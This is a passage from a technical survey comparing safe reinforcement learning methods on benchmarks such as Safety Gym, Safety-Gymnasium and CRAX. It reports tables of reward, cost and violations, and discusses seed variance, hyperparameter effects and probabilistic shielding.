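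The experiments compared PPO and TRPO, with and without multipliers, and CPO. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the cost limit was 25 and each result came from three seeds. The point and car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The table shows averages over all 18 environments as multiples of PPO's scores. Excess cost is the amount over the limit at the end of training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
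|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrange multipliers removed nearly all the excess cost but also most of the reward. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although plain PPO learned to walk and complete tasks. A robot that hardly moves can easily satisfy a cost limit, so Doggo's low cost is weak evidence of safe behaviour.

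Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. With Doggo, its excess cost was slightly higher than that of PPO, which had no constraint. They blamed errors in CPO's approximations, which they thought mattered more on these tasks because they were harder than CPO's original ones.

The Safety Gym study also left out a part of the original method that adds the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state to the cost, which gives CPO a safety margin. But Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO came close to meeting its limits even without this part, so the omission probably does not explain the whole failure. Achiam was also a lead author of the Safety Gym study, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely.

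CPO again finished over the cost limit on average when Milosevic and colleagues later tested C-TRPO and nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per task. C-TRPO finished within the limit, earned about as much reward as the leading methods, and had less total excess cost during training than the other high-reward methods. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished within the limit, but its cost oscillated around the limit for much of training.

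P3O had the lowest total excess cost in that comparison. It also earned less reward, because its policies ended far below the limit.

### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026. It runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor, so it can train agents up to about 200 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. The team used the extra speed to train each agent for 500 million steps and to repeat most experiments with ten seeds.

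CRAX has eight tasks. A point robot reaches goals, runs in a circle or pushes a block. A humanoid walks under a speed limit or a low ceiling. A six-legged "spider" walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged walker steps around hazards, and a robot arm reaches for targets. Each task has three levels of difficulty, making 24 environments. The winner in each environment is the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below the limit of 25.

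| Method | Wins | Safe, all levels | Safe, Level 1 | Safe, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 | 1 | 50% | 88% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| PPO with Sauté | 1 | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 75% | 38% |

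PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, while P3O and FOCOPS performed best in the most environments. The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks but was too small for most of the hard ones.

The results for individual environments show how uneven the methods are. Each cell gives reward and cost.

| Method | Reaching goals, Level 2 | Pushing a block, Level 1 | Humanoid speed limit, Level 1 |
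|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.0 / 97.3 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| Fixed penalty | 23.5 / 50.2 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 2,221 / 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 / 7.3 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| PID control | 25.6 / 25.3 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 2,416 / 14.3 |
| Sauté | 61.3 / 126.9 | 41.7 / 244.3 | 2,867 / 481 |
| P3O | 64.1 / 23.4 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 1,626 / 19.3 |
| FOCOPS | 73.3 / 24.6 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 228 / 3.1 |
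| CRPO | 18.9 / 26.1 | 17.3 / 25.0 | 2,824 / 29.0 |

FOCOPS was the best safe method on both point-robot tasks but barely learned the walking task. Its reward on the goal task was more than twice that of unconstrained PPO. A constraint cannot raise the maximum achievable reward, so PPO's reward must have been well below that maximum. Differences between these methods therefore reflect both how well each one learns and how it handles cost.

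The counts of safe environments also don't show how badly a method failed the safety test. CRPO failed in ten environments, but in seven of them its cost was between 25.0 and 26.3. Sauté's failures included costs of several hundred. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was a cost of 25.3. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS earned the highest reward of any constrained method, but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost was 24.9 and FOCOPS's was 25.1.

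In three environments, unconstrained PPO finished below the limit of 25 without any safety method. On the hardest spider task, every constrained method that met the limit earned a reward of 0.1 or less. This includes P3O, whose reward of 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins.

### Violations during CRAX training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured cumulative violation, defined in the first section, for four methods on the Level 1 tasks. P3O had the most on five of the eight tasks, but not on the circle task. No method ever exceeded the limit on the other two.

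P3O's worst result was on the humanoid speed task, where its average overshoot across training was larger than the cost limit of 25. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so a run contains at least 250,000 episodes, and the total excess is more than six million units of cost. The final policy still counted as safe, with a cost of 19.3.

P3O also learned fastest. Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed as the average reward over all of training, relative to the best final reward of any constrained method. P3O scored 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PID control 0.48. PID control had smaller violations than the standard multiplier on every task where either one exceeded the limit, as Stooke and colleagues' work would suggest.

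These results conflict with the C-TRPO study, where P3O had the lowest excess cost during training. The tasks and the length of training differ, but P3O's settings may also be part of the reason. CRAX starts the penalty factor at 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.1 when the cost is too high. The factor would need 80 increases to reach 20, the value used from the start of the original P3O experiments. With such a small factor, P3O would behave almost like plain PPO for its first few dozen updates, so it would learn quickly but often violate the limit.

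### Starting from an unsafe policy

A designer may want to train an agent on the task first and add safety later. Tomilin and colleagues tested this approach on four of the hardest CRAX environments. They trained plain PPO for half the usual number of steps, then used its policy as the starting point for each safe method.

On the walker task, agents that started from the unsafe policy made better use of their cost allowance than agents trained from scratch, which were too cautious and left much of it unused. Starting from the unsafe policy did not help on the goal task, and on the arm task every method except FOCOPS finished over the limit. An unsafe starting policy can therefore be hard to correct, and outside a simulator the first half of this training would be the most dangerous part.

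Starting with easier levels of the same task worked more often. It improved results for the walker and the humanoid under a low ceiling, and for every method except PID control on the arm task. The cost limit stays in force throughout.

### Learning from images

Most CRAX agents receive exact measurements such as joint positions and distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS from small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned a meaningful policy, not even PPO, which had no cost limit.

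On the three point-robot tasks, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the robot than with exact measurements, and even less with an outside camera. Keeping costs within the limit was also harder with cameras, especially the outside one. An agent that cannot reliably see a hazard has trouble learning which of its actions caused a cost.

Tomilin and colleagues compared methods on *HASARD*, a set of video games in which agents learn from images. On the easiest level, PID control and P3O earned the most reward within the cost limit, while Sauté often exceeded it. On the next level, only PPO-Lagrangian consistently kept its cost near the limit.

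### Reusing old experience

Ray and colleagues expected methods that store past violations to cause fewer new ones. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian on four Level 1 environments, which partly tests this expectation. Both methods trained for 500 million steps, and SAC-Lagrangian used each stored step about 16 times.

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit in all four environments. It earned a reward of 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and slightly more than PPO-Lagrangian on the arm task. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on the goal task and on a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot. SAC-Lagrangian's costs on those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, so it gave up reward by staying far below the limit.

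SAC took about three times as long to run as PPO; on the arm task, a full run took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO. The extra time matters little in a simulator, but the comparison does not measure whether SAC can learn from fewer steps, which is its main potential advantage. The four-legged robot makes 20 decisions per second, so 500 million steps would take a physical robot about 290 days. An engineer with a real robot would need to know which method causes fewer violations in the first few hours.

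### How seeds and settings change the ranking

The outcome of a reinforcement learning run depends partly on random factors, including the network's initial weights and the actions the agent samples. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the Level 1 tasks and calculated how uncertainty shrinks as the number of seeds grows. The table shows the average half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean.

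| Seeds | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, an average score of 100 could therefore mean a true average from 60 to 140. Safety Gym used three seeds per environment, although averaging over 18 environments makes its overall results more reliable than those for any single task. Many of the studies in earlier sections used five seeds. With ten seeds, the uncertainty in CRAX was still about 30% for the block, spider and walker tasks, but only about 5% for the goal and circle tasks.

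A narrow interval can also be misleading. On the arm and block tasks, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Settings had an even larger effect. The main CRAX experiments used a PPO clip range of ε = 0.3. Tomilin and colleagues tried smaller values in a separate test with three seeds and 300 million steps. The table shows the rewards on the easiest block-pushing task, where every cost was between 24.6 and 25.9.

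| Method | Clip range 0.3 | Clip range 0.2 | Clip range 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PID control | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

With a clip range of 0.3, all three methods scored below FOCOPS's 50.3 in the same test, but with 0.1 they all scored above it. Tuning also helped FOCOPS, whose reward on this task rose to 71.2 in another test with a weaker penalty on KL divergence. FOCOPS's lead on the block task in the main results may therefore be due more to the clip range than to how the methods handle cost.

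On the arm task, reducing the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38.0 to 108.7 and P3O's from 28.9 to 116.4. FOCOPS scored 112.9. The smaller clip range made little difference on the goal task.

Increasing the entropy bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 also raised the three PPO variants' scores to between 70 and 75 on the block task. With no bonus, PPO-Lagrangian scored 4.7. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no benefit from an entropy bonus on ordinary control tasks, but it may help here because a penalty for danger can make an agent stop exploring too soon. Cornelisse and colleagues warned of this problem in simulated drivers.

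The final costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS varied much less across settings than their rewards did. On the goal and block tasks, final costs were within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly all settings. The evidence that these methods can meet an average cost limit is therefore stronger than the evidence about which one earns the most reward.

Sauté was the exception. On the goal task, none of the three discounts tried for its safety budget produced a policy that was both safe and useful. Its cost was 99.8 with a discount of 0.95 and 93.6 with 0.99. At 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2, but the reward fell to −0.6.

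The tests of the clip range report results only for finished policies. In the three-action example, halving the clip range doubled the number of updates needed to abandon a dangerous action. A smaller range could therefore improve the final reward and still cause more harm early in training, and CRAX has not settled whether it does.

The same method can learn at different speeds on nearly the same task in different software. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. Both agents reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near 25, but the CRAX agent needed about 1.0 million steps and the Safety-Gymnasium agent about 1.9 million.

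### What a cost limit of 25 measures

None of these benchmarks tests whether a method can avoid catastrophes. An agent that incurred a cost of exactly 25 in every 1,000-step episode would accumulate 12.5 million units of cost over 500 million steps without exceeding the limit.

A limit this loose also makes learning easier, because almost every batch contains both safe and unsafe steps for the algorithm to learn from. Tests on a benchmark with frequent minor costs cannot show how multipliers and penalties fail when most batches contain no catastrophe.

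Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, all well above zero, and the method adjusted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### Penalties and blockers on the same tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, a November 2026 study, compares a fixed penalty, a multiplier and a blocker in the same PPO agent. It uses two city maps, and the larger is the one with the school and the military zone from the section on masks. On both maps, pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal in about half the episodes. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, so it has to turn away from danger early.

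Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a violation ends the episode. Most of the agents choose between options, which are multi-step behaviours. Each option here takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction.

The study's shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the estimated chance that the whole option will be safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If an option takes ten steps and each is 99% safe, its estimated safety is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A written rule supplies the safety of each step, and a second network learns to predict the safety of the remaining steps.

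This is a softer kind of masking. In the three-action example, the estimated safety of A, B and C would be 1, 0.9 and 0. The shield would change a uniform policy to 53% A, 47% B and 0% C, which would still cause about 97 catastrophes in a batch of 2,048 steps. The shield also has little effect on a policy that strongly prefers a slightly risky action. If PPO learned to give B a probability of 99%, the shield would reduce it only to 98.9%.

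Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The figures show how many fewer total violations the shielded agents had than each alternative.

| Map and alternative | Shield trained beforehand | Shield trained during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, multiplier | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small map, multiplier | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small map, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
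| Small map, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

All the methods learned good routes on the small map. On the large map, only the agents with the new shield, the multiplier or no safety method consistently reached the goal. The agent with the one-step shield, which checks single moves instead of whole options, never solved the large map.

The tuning runs on the large map tested six fixed penalties between 0.1 and 1, with five seeds each. All six produced a return of zero and about 140 to 147 violations. Even the weakest penalty stopped the agent from learning the long detour, and making it ten times larger did not make the agent safer. On the small map, the returns were 0.68 to 0.72, with 94 to 112 violations.

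For the multiplier, the study tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size, with three seeds each. These are the large-map results with a cost limit of 0:

| Step size | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 | 206 |

A slow multiplier probably succeeded because it gave the agent time to find the goal before the penalty became large, but the agent committed hundreds of violations in that time. A fast multiplier reduced violations but also prevented the agent from learning the task. The study chose a setting with a return of 0.60 and 773 violations. The shield that learned during the task was much safer than the multiplier, since an 83% reduction from 773 would leave about 130 violations.

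The comparison favours the option shield because it is given a correct written rule and perfect sensor readings, while the penalty methods have to learn what is dangerous through violations. The near-zero totals also exclude any violations that occurred while the pretrained shield was learning. The one-step shield is a fairer comparison because it has the same rule and sensors, and the option shield still had far fewer violations than it did on the small map.

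*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar advantage for a different shield. It compared shielded PPO with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on five small tasks, including crossing a bridge over lava and managing a media stream. The shielded agent met its safety requirement throughout training and afterwards, and it got the highest possible reward, or nearly so, on four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but neither got good rewards on every task.

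The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on the two bridge tasks, where the shortest route is too dangerous and the agent had to find a longer one. According to the option-shielding study, this kind of shield needs more information about the environment than the study's own shield.

In the robot-command study from the section on masks, Kuzmenko and Shvai also compared the mask with the multiplier, using the same network design and 600,000 training steps for each, and the mask was safer. In all three studies, the blocker had safety information that the multiplier lacked.
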